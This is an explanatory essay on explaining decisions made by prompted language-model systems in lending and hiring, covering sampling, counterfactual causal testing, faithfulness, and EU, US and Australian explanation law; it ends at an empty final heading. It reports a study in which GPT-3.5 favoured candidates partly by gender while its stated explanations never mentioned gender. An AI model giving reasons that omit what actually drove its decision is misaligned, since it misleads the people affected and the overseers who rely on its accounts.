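# Explaining Decisions Made by a Prompted AI Model: What Can Be Disclosed and Whether It Is True

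## How a prompted model reaches a decision, and what counts as its cause

A prompted decision system is a general-purpose AI model that decides cases by following a written instruction, usually with the help of documents that software looks up for each case. The model is a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Nobody trains it for the particular job. A lender, an employer or a public office writes in ordinary language what it wants decided, attaches the case file and reads the answer. The company that builds and supplies the model is the provider, and the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people is the deployer. It is usually the deployer that owes those people an explanation.

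People already use language models to screen job applications and grade written work, according to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), and a rejected applicant may well have a right to ask why. European data protection law provides for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but experts still dispute what that phrase means, according to *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR* (Douglas, 2025). In a prompted system, the logic is hard to find because the system consists of a page of plain-language instructions and a model made of billions of numbers.

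Some systems look like prompted models from outside but reach decisions differently. In credit scoring, statistical models trained on past loans still dominate, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a growing practice of passing such a model's numerical output to a language model, which turns it into prose but plays no part in the decision. Typed decision models, which came onto the market in September 2026, choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. They write no text, as Tang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Typed Decision Models*, so they offer no reasons to check.

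### An invented loan application

Take an invented case. A woman applies to a lender for €3,000, and the lender's system rejects her.

| Part of the system | Contents in the invented case |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the lender's standing instruction) | Judge the applicant's ability to repay. Be cautious with irregular income. Disregard where the applicant lives. |
| Case file | €3,000 requested; 8 months in her current job; some existing debt; her postcode |
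| Retrieved passage | A clause of the lender's policy on jobs held for under 12 months |
| Output | Rejection, citing short employment and existing debt |

The answer looks good. Both reasons come from her file, any credit officer would recognise them, and the postcode is not among them. But it is still unclear whether the model rejected her for those reasons.

### From the file to the letter

First, ordinary software combines the system prompt with the case file and searches a store of the lender's documents, a step called retrieval. The search finds the clause on short employment, presumably because the file mentions 8 months in a job. The software then sends all of this to the model as one long text, which includes both the postcode and the instruction to disregard it.

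The model then computes. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and from these and its weights (the numbers it learned in training, which stay the same from case to case) it works out a score for every token that could come next. The vocabulary runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the arithmetic that follows. The scores become probabilities through this formula:

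probability of a token = exp(its score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. In their toy example, a customer-service program has four possible next tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The most likely token's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at 2. The software draws a token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole computation for the next token, so one early draw can change everything that follows.

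Each token depends only on the text before it, so if a system prints its verdict before its reasons, the printed reasons cannot have produced the verdict, though they may accurately describe what did. If the model first writes a reasoning trace (the text it writes while working towards an answer), the trace can influence the verdict, though it may not.

The random draw can change which candidates are shortlisted for a job. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, ran the same 572 CVs through two OpenAI models seven times. They treated the five CVs with the best average score for each job as the proper shortlist. On average, 18% of these dropped out in a given run with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 30% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Part of this came from ties at the cut-off. The verdict of "fit" or "not fit" was steadier, differing from the CV's usual verdict in 1.7% of cases with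 Sol and 5.6% with Luna. The obvious remedy would be to lower the temperature, but these models accept a custom temperature only with reasoning switched off.

The probabilities themselves also shift slightly between runs because of numerical differences in how the hardware does the sums. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the shifts negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. So results are least stable for borderline applicants, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

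At this point the model has produced only text. Another piece of software, the parser, has to find the verdict in it, and parsers can make mistakes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models pick one of several options and name one they had ruled out. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, one parsing rule returned the option the model had just rejected. Validation caught the fault in this research pipeline. A lender whose parser had a similar fault would send out refusals that the model never wrote, and studying the model would not explain them.

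Finally, a person may have to sign off on the decision. If the credit officer reads the file and sometimes overrules the model, the officer's judgement helps decide the case, and an explanation that covers only the model is incomplete. If the officer approves whatever arrives, the sign-off has no effect on the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice took a comparable view of credit scores in 2023. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the German consumer federation vzbv, the court held that a score already counts as the automated decision if it decisively settles whether someone gets a contract.

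### When the formula is the logic

The contrast is sharpest with a points-based score. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, introduced a new one on 17 March 2026. It replaced about 250 data points with twelve criteria, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. The score runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA says anyone can add up the points.

The points SCHUFA awards are public. For the age of a person's oldest bank contract, it gives 0 points if the contract is under three months old, 12 after one year, 23 after four years, 49 after ten and the maximum of 69 after twenty. For payment defaults, it gives 264 points to someone with none and 100 to someone who has just settled one, which rises to 152 two years later. It calculates no score while a default is still open.

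With such a table, a reader can explain a score by looking up twelve rows, and can just as easily work out what would change it. For example, the score would be 37 points higher if the oldest contract were ten years old instead of one. A careful reader can also spot oddities. Someone with no bank contract gets 18 points, so opening a first account immediately lowers that person's score by 18 points, and a year later the score has regained only 12 of them.

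Banks consider more than the score, and SCHUFA says about 25% of its former industry-score customers have switched to the new one. But the published table fully explains the logic of the score itself. Publishing a language model's weights would not explain its decisions in the same way, because no row in them corresponds to "months in current job" and the same weights are used for unrelated tasks, such as writing a sonnet. The system prompt is readable, but it doesn't specify how to weigh 8 months in a job against the modest size of a loan. The model determines that weighting in a way that nobody wrote down.

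Douglas makes a similar contrast with a decision tree for credit, where an official can trace every step from income and employment history to the result. Douglas argues that explanation methods for language models only approximate the real path, so a right to explanation is feasible only for models simple enough to trace. This seems right about the path, but it seems to overlook that causes can be identified without tracing every step. A doctor can establish that a drug lowers blood pressure by giving it to some patients and not others, without tracing every molecule. The same sort of experiment can be run on a prompted system, and much more cheaply.

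### Cause as a difference under change

A part of the input or of the system is a cause of a decision if changing it, while everything else stays the same, changes the outcome or its probability. For a rejection this means comparing two quantities:

P(reject | input) and P(reject | input with one element changed)

The first is the probability of rejection given this input. The deployer can estimate both by running each version many times and counting the rejections. In the invented loan case, the rejection rate is the share of runs that end in rejection.

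Suppose a lender's records show that applicants with short employment histories fare worse. These applicants may also be younger and have more debt, so the records alone don't show which of these factors the system responds to. We can test each factor by changing it in one applicant's file, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the decision changes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on this idea, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal inference.

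Their opening example illustrates the method with an old model, GPT-3.5. The researchers described two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities, and asked which was better qualified. Over 100 trials, the model chose the younger candidate, the woman, 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the two genders and changed nothing else. The model now chose the younger candidate, a man, only 30% of the time. Gender was therefore a cause of the answer, since swapping it changed the rate by 44 percentage points, yet none of the model's explanations mentioned it. The test required only the ability to send questions and collect answers, not access to the weights.

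Matton and colleagues formally measure an element's effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over all the other values the element could take. It is zero if the change makes no difference, and about 0.42 for the gender swap. The measure handles questions with many possible answers, but it is never negative, so it shows that an element mattered but not in which direction it changed the decision. A rejected applicant will want to know the direction, so the difference between two rejection rates is more useful to her.

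The definition is simple to state, but applying it takes some decisions that affect the result.

One choice the tester must make is what to change the element to. In SCHUFA's table, a one-year-old bank contract scores 11 points lower than a four-year-old one and 57 points lower than a twenty-year-old one, so neither figure is the single effect of the contract's age. In the loan case, the tester could likewise change 8 months in a job to 13 months or ten years, or delete the entry, which is a removal test. These tests address different questions and may well give different results.

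The tester must also decide what to hold fixed. If the tester changes the applicant's time in the job from 8 months to 24 and reruns the whole system, the retrieval step may no longer bring in the clause on jobs held for under 12 months. Any drop in the rejection rate then combines the effect of the entry with the effect of the missing clause. If the tester freezes the retrieved text, only the entry's own effect is left, but the model now reads a clause that plainly does not apply to the applicant. Rerunning the whole system is closer to what would happen if a real applicant waited and applied again, while freezing the text is closer to showing how the number affected the model's decision. A report should state which test was used.

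Causes are harder to identify when several things would each have been enough to produce the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the case of a family applying for public housing in the United States whose assets exceed the $100,000 limit and who also own a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies them, so a test that changes one element at a time would wrongly find that neither was a cause. This situation is common. In six of the seven rule systems examined, when two or more independent reasons supported a refusal, correcting any single one left the person refused in at least 95% of cases. Those systems used fixed rules with exact answers, but a prompted model could behave similarly. If short employment and existing debt would each be enough for the model to reject the invented application, removing them one at a time will make both seem to have no effect.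 The test can avoid this error by treating a group of elements as one element, and by changing the suspected causes together as well as singly.

### Causes of a probability

One recalculation is enough to show whether a change would have altered the result of a fixed formula, but not the result of a system that selects its output at random.

Suppose a system rejects a file in 90 runs out of 100, and rejects the same file with one entry changed in 60 out of 100. The entry affects how often the system rejects the file, but it may not have caused a particular rejection. Suppose also that each run draws a random number between 0 and 1, and that the system rejects the original file if the number is below 0.9 and the changed file if it is below 0.6. If the system rejected a person's original file, her number was below 0.9. There is a two in three chance (0.6 / 0.9) that it was also below 0.6, in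 which case the system would have rejected her with either entry. So the original entry raised her risk of rejection by 30 percentage points but probably didn't change the outcome in her case.

The lender could, in principle, reproduce her rejection by replaying the same random draw. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the randomness comes from a computer program, and that a run is fully repeatable once the random state, the weights, the input, the sampling procedure and the numerical environment are all fixed. But the lender could not quite replay that draw on an edited file. The edit leads to different text, so the same random numbers fall on different tokens, and it is no longer clear what "the same draw" would mean. A deployer that rents its model from a provider also usually has no control over the numerical environment.

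An honest claim about a single decision has the form "this entry raised the probability of rejection from here to there". It also needs a baseline, because the model's decisions can vary even when the input stays the same. About 30% of the top-five candidates fall off GPT-6 Luna's shortlists when the model is run again with nothing changed. When Ul Haq and colleagues added one line to each CV stating a gender, an ethnicity or a region, or giving a name that suggested one, between 24.5% and 50% fell off. Someone who ran each version only once could easily have mistaken noise for discrimination, or missed real discrimination hidden by the noise.

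### Faithful, plausible and justified

An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the decision, and plausible if it convinces its readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) credits the notion of faithfulness to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) and stresses that fluent, persuasive text can lack it. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, adds truthfulness, meaning agreement with the facts. The invented rejection is truthful as far as it goes, since the applicant has been in her job for 8 months and has debts, but it is faithful only if those facts caused the model's decision.

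An explanation can be unfaithful in two ways. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* calls an explanation incomplete if it leaves out something that affected the decision, and unsound if it cites something that did not. If the postcode raised the invented applicant's rejection rate and the debt had no effect on it, the lender's letter would have both faults, because it cites the debt and omits the postcode. A reader could not detect either fault from the letter alone.

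Researchers define faithfulness differently. Herrera's definition concerns the model's internal reasoning, so it requires more than a list of causes. A removal test could show that the applicant's debt mattered without showing whether the model weighed it against her ability to repay or just reacted to the word "debt". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical definition, in which an explanation is faithful if reading it helps people predict the model's answers to similar cases. This is appealing because an applicant deciding whether to try again in six months needs that kind of prediction. But an explanation could improve people's predictions overall and still omit what decided a particular case, so the causal sense is safer for someone contesting her own rejection.

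A justification gives reasons that would make a decision right under the applicable rules, whether or not those reasons produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a similar distinction for human conduct, between "normative" reasons, which favour an action, and "motivating" reasons, for which someone acts. The lender's clause on short employment might fully justify the rejection yet have had no influence on the model. In that case, an official who cites the clause to defend the decision shows that a rejection was permissible but does not explain why this one happened.

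It also works the other way round. SCHUFA's score gives between 0 and 94 points for the time a person has lived at the same address, so here the cause is public and exact. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one person asked a consumer advice centre in Hesse, in a complaint that vzbv collected. SCHUFA has a reply, which is that people who moved recently run into payment difficulties more often. Whether a statistical link like that is a good enough reason to mark down someone who moved for work is a question about fairness, and no further measurement of the formula will answer it. (vzbv warns that its cases show nothing about how common such complaints are.)

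An explanation can describe what tends to influence a system's decisions or what influenced one particular decision. SCHUFA's table does both, because anyone can put a person's data into it and read off the result. With a prompted system, the general explanation may not hold for a particular decision. Matton and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness separately for single questions and for whole datasets, and they note that the same element can push the answer one way in one case and the other way in the next. Averaged over many cases, such an element may appear to have no effect. A lender might also find that existing debt raises the rejection rate across thousands of applications and tell the invented applicant so. The statement would be true, but her own debt might still have made no difference to her case.

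## What the law requires to be explained

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the fullest judicial account so far of what must be explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract. The court interpreted two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

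### A phone contract at €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The court papers call her CK.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had told her only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that she could not work out from this information how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

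CK challenged the city's decision, and the Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent her, including the score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the disclosed score would not have explained the result that was used against her.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list of what CK should receive:

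- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account. The Vienna court thought no one could verify the account with less, and asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

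### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court first compared the law's wording in different EU languages. For "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese versions stress that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it should be important. The Court treated these senses as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court based its test on these two terms.

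The Court's main argument, though, was that a person cannot properly use her right to contest an automated decision unless she first understands "the reasons which led to that decision". In paragraph 57 it therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) gives her a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for her. Experts may still dispute other aspects of the GDPR's phrase, but the judgment settles that a general description of the system is not enough.

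Under paragraph 58, the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" when it used her data to reach a specific result. Under paragraph 59, it cannot comply by simply sending a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list is therefore not a complete answer, although nothing in the judgment stops a company from disclosing a formula alongside an explanation. SCHUFA's points table, which a reader can add up by hand, seems much simpler than the kind of formula the Court had in mind.

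Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which goes slightly further than that paragraph but fits the rest of the reasoning. The same paragraph requires the company to explain the operations however complex they are, so a lender cannot avoid explaining them by saying that its model has billions of weights and that nobody understands them.

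Paragraph 62 gives a more practical example. For profiling like that in CK's case, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Because the Court leaves that finding to the national court and gives the method only as an example, a lender that sends a counterfactual explanation has a good argument that it has complied, but no guarantee that a court will agree.

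The Court then turned to the contradictory score. If Dun & Bradstreet had never given CK the profile it sent to the phone company, she could obtain it through her ordinary right of access to personal data. If that profile differed from the disclosed score, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result. The word "actually" in the test is therefore important, because Dun & Bradstreet's account of "equal weighting" was no use to CK if the assessment that lost her the contract had worked in another way.

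The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the recipient can verify its accuracy herself. The Court's answer includes no such condition. The company must give CK a true account, but she has no automatic right to the material she would need to check it. If she doubts the account, she has to persuade an authority or a court to examine that material.

### Who decides what is secret

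Dun & Bradstreet's trade secrecy argument had some basis in Austrian law, which as a rule denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow national law to set such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case.

If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can order full disclosure, partial disclosure or possibly no disclosure of a particular item, but under the GDPR's preamble the process should not end in a refusal to provide any information at all.

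EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable efforts to keep it secret. In trade secret litigation, judges can limit access to the information to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and the lawyers. They can also publish a version of the judgment with the secrets removed. The Vienna court raised the possibility of a similar arrangement for explanations, in which a judge would check the company's account on the person's behalf.

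A lender that uses a prompted system could plausibly claim that its system prompt and some of its internal lending policies are trade secrets. Under this procedure, it would have to show them to a judge. The weights would be harder to produce if the lender rents its model from a provider, because it has never had them. But even with the weights, a judge would not know why the model rejected anyone, and would learn much more from being allowed to run test cases through the system.

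### A system that has no formula

The expert's list is suited to a system that assigns a value to each factor and combines the values by a rule. In the invented loan case, the lender could supply only the first item, the applicant's data, because there is no formula to disclose. The model did not assign a fixed number of points to 8 months in a job, or group job lengths into intervals within which 8 and 11 months would count the same.

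The Court's own test is easier to apply. The procedure runs from the case file through retrieval and the model to the parser and any human sign-off, and the lender can describe it truthfully in half a page. The principles are harder to describe. The system prompt contains some, such as disregarding where the applicant lives, but these are only the principles the lender told the model to apply. If the postcode still raises the rejection rate, a letter telling the applicant that the lender ignores postcodes describes a principle the lender did not actually apply. The letter would repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake even if everyone at the lender believed it.

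The question of which data the system "used" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean all the data in the model's input, including the postcode, or only the data that made a difference to the decision. A list of everything in the input is easy to produce and accurate in the first sense, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it, because the model receives the whole file regardless of which parts affect the decision.

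The better reading of the judgment is that an explanation must be faithful to what caused the decision. A lender might reply that the Court was considering conventional scoring, not experiments on a language model, and required only an honest description of the design. But the Court wanted people to understand the reasons which *led to* the decision, and it required an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism. It is hard to see how a lender could meet that standard by describing reasons that had no effect. Some argue that a good justification should be enough, but that dispute is about how to write the explanation.

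If this reading is right, the lender can find most of the information it owes the applicant by changing her data and running the case again. This is also the kind of information that paragraph 62 describes. Nobody can trace the model's computation in a form that she could follow, but paragraph 59 shows that she isn't owed that. The lender needs access to its own system and enough runs to separate an effect from noise.

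### Whose decision it is

The GDPR right applies only if the decision is solely automated, which gives companies two ways to argue that it doesn't apply. One is to say that another company made the decision. SCHUFA argued in case C-634/21 that it only supplied scores and that the banks decided. In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this argument for scores that play a decisive part in the decision, because it was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for the logic of a score it had not calculated, and the credit bureau that knew the logic would not have to explain it to her.

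The ruling could matter for AI services that lenders buy from other firms. A software firm that writes the prompt, runs the model and sells finished verdicts to lenders closely resembles SCHUFA, provided that the lenders generally follow its verdicts. A provider that only rents out a general-purpose model does not, because the lender chooses the instruction and the purpose. In that ordinary case the lender both produces the score and makes the decision, so it cannot refer the applicant to anyone else for an explanation.

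The other argument is that a human made the decision. Suppose that, in the invented case, a credit officer signs every rejection. To test whether the officer's review makes a difference, the lender adds 20 plainly wrong rejections to the officer's queue, planning to withdraw them before any letters go out. The officer signs 19 of them. The model's verdict would then determine the outcome almost regardless of what the officer saw, and the lender would struggle to argue that its decisions were not automated.

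If the officer had caught 19 of the 20, the lender could fairly claim that a person decides, and the applicant might lose her right under Article 15(1)(h). That result is awkward because the model could still have influenced the officer's view of her file. Two newer EU laws cover decisions that a person makes under a model's influence.

### The new rules on consumer credit

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) applies from 20 November 2026. Its Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data. The word "solely" does not appear, so a lender cannot avoid the duty to explain by having an officer sign the result.

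Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, identifies three safeguards in the provision. A consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation, express her own point of view, and ask for a review of both the assessment and its outcome. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing. The Directive treats all three safeguards as forms of human intervention, so the consumer should be able to get a person to go through her case with her. That person will need a true explanation to give her, and an officer who has only the model's two-line output can read it aloud but cannot say whether the 8 months or the debt made the difference.

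Article 18(8) requires an explanation of the assessment itself, although it contains no phrase like "actually applied". The Court of Justice would probably read it in the light of *Dun & Bradstreet*, because Article 18(8) and the provision interpreted in that case both use the idea of "logic" and are both meant to let a person challenge the result.

A directive takes effect through national law, and countries have adopted theirs at different times. Germany's new credit law has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers instalment loans, small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers, according to *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, from the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Austria's Verbraucherkreditgesetz 2026 took effect the same day, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), from the Austrian retail association Handelsverband. Spain was late, and in October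 2026 Brussels gave it two months to adapt its rules, as the Spanish outlet Qué! reported in *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026). Until a country passes its law, a consumer generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private lender, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A Spanish applicant who is refused a loan before Spain passes its law would do better to start with the GDPR.

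### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains its own right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for judging creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text of *Article 86* published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, she can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

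It is hard to establish whether she can do so today. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain most duties for high-risk systems. These sections now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it is not listed in the postponement. The *Article 86* page on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the date. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), warns businesses more generally not to assume a blanket postponement.

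Article 86 applies only to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III systems get that status from Article 6(2), which has been postponed along with the rest of section 1 of Chapter III. A lender can therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 applies to none of them until then. An applicant can answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators named the postponed sections one by one and could easily have added Article 86. She can also point out that they delayed those sections because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, and that a lender does not need a technical standard to tell her why it turned her down.

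Her reading fits the words of the postponement better, but she could still lose her case because of Article 111(2). As amended, it provides that "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date. The Act defines operators to include deployers, so, read literally, a private lender whose system was running in 2026 is outside the whole Act, including Article 86, until it significantly changes the design after December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte describe the exemption more narrowly, as relief from the "high-risk obligations", which might leave the right to an explanation intact. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event.

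It is also unclear what counts as a significant change to the design of a prompted system. A lender may rewrite its system prompt every month and move to a new model when the provider withdraws the old one. Changing the model could alter every borderline decision even if the lender's own software stays the same. It would be strange to call that the same design, but the Regulation contains no test for deciding.

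Even if Article 86 is already in force, people may not know they have a reason to invoke it. The duty to tell them that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is in section 3 of Chapter III, and it also doesn't start until December 2027.

Article 86 has formally been in force since August 2026, but an applicant would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027, and against an older private system perhaps for some time after that. She may not need it, because the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it, and for consumer credit both the GDPR and the new Directive may do so. A contribution from the research programme AlgoSoc describes Article 86 as lingering in the shadow of the GDPR right. It should be more useful outside lending, for example to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading a model's assessment. The recruiter's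 involvement may defeat the GDPR claim, and recruitment has no equivalent of the credit Directive.

The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard carries over to Article 86, so the explanation must give the reasons actually used. It relies on the shared words "meaningful" and "explanation", and on the Court's method of working out the content of the right from its purpose. The argument from purpose is stronger, because people need the explanation to decide whether to complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 or to bring a discrimination claim, and an invented reason would mislead them about both. As for the shared wording, "the main elements of the decision taken" could describe the official grounds in a refusal letter, and Article 86 does not refer to logic.

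BEUC, an interest group, wants official guidelines to settle such questions. It wants deployers to offer explanations without being asked, and to give reasons within a short deadline when they refuse a request. Deployers currently have no duty to follow these proposals.

### What may change in the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. The present article gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions, with exceptions. The proposed version would instead permit solely automated decisions when one of the existing conditions is met. It would also clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders would no longer have to worry about the objection that automation cannot be necessary because people assessed loans for centuries.

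The Commission's version keeps the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision, and does not rewrite Article 15(1)(h). The reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet* rests on those provisions, so it would still hold. Another proposed change would let companies refuse abusive access requests made for purposes unrelated to data protection. Some lenders may try to use it against rejected applicants, but they should have little success, because contesting an automated decision is itself a right under the GDPR.

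The amendments are not yet law. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament must also agree to the final wording. Until then, the current Article 22 applies.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had a narrower and more concrete duty for decades. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The creditor cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

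The commentary requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. A creditor that uses a scoring system must name every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. If the postcode was a principal reason in the invented case, a letter citing only short employment and debt would breach that standard. But the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of employment" as a reason without telling her whether another four months would have helped.

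A prompted model doesn't fit well into Regulation B's two categories of credit evaluation. A "credit scoring system" must be statistically derived from data on borrowers and validated, and every other method is "judgmental". A general-purpose model with a page of instructions appears to be judgmental. For judgmental systems, the commentary ties the reasons to what the *person* making the decision actually reviewed in the applicant's record. If there is no such person, a lender might argue that the model "reviewed" the entire file and that any item in it can be cited. That would defeat the requirement that the reasons be accurate, and a lender would be safer to report the factors that changed the outcome.

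The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, applied it to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it warned that a creditor's failure to understand its own method is no defence, and in 2023 that creditors cannot just tick the nearest reason on a sample form. The Bureau has since cut back heavily on guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025, so anyone citing a circular should check its status first. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

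### California, Colorado and Australia

California's privacy agency issued rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The officer who approved 19 wrong rejections out of 20 would probably fail the second requirement.

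A Californian consumer can ask what the business used the technology for, how its logic processed her information to produce an output about her, and what the outcome was. This is close to the EU's approach, since a general description of the system would not tell her how it had processed her information. Unlike in the EU, a business may withhold trade secrets without first submitting them to a judge. California's privacy law also exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers. That exemption will cover many loan applications, so the rules are likely to matter more to rejected job applicants than to rejected borrowers.

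Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. As passed, it required a deployer to tell a person the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how and how much the AI system contributed to it, and the types and sources of data the system processed. No other American provision so clearly separated the system's contribution from the decision as a whole. The legislature later delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow time to rework it. The 2024 text is an interesting model, but deployers cannot rely on it to describe their current duties.

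Australian law requires much less. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. They must also list the kinds of these decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds in which a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision. A lender could comply by publishing the same paragraph for every customer, which would tell a rejected applicant that software assesses loan applications but nothing about her own application.

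The table sets these duties side by side. Colorado's row describes the law as first passed.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What | Must the reasons be the ones actually used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, including a scorer whose score is decisive | A person subject to a solely automated decision, on request | The procedure and principles applied to her data | Yes |
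| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The creditor | A consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing, on request | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing | Probably, by analogy with the GDPR |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer of a high-risk system listed in Annex III | A person significantly and, in her view, adversely affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unsettled; BEUC argues that they must |
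| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The creditor | An applicant refused credit | The specific principal reasons | Yes |
| California, from January 2027 | A business whose technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | A consumer, on request | The purpose, the logic as applied to her information, and the outcome | In substance yes, but the business may withhold trade secrets |
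| Colorado, 2024 law as first passed | The deployer | A person who received an adverse decision | The principal reasons, the AI system's contribution and the data | Yes, on its wording |
| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | An organisation under the Privacy Act | The public, through a privacy policy | The kinds of information and decisions involved | No; it owes no reasons for individual decisions |

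## Recording the decision and running it again

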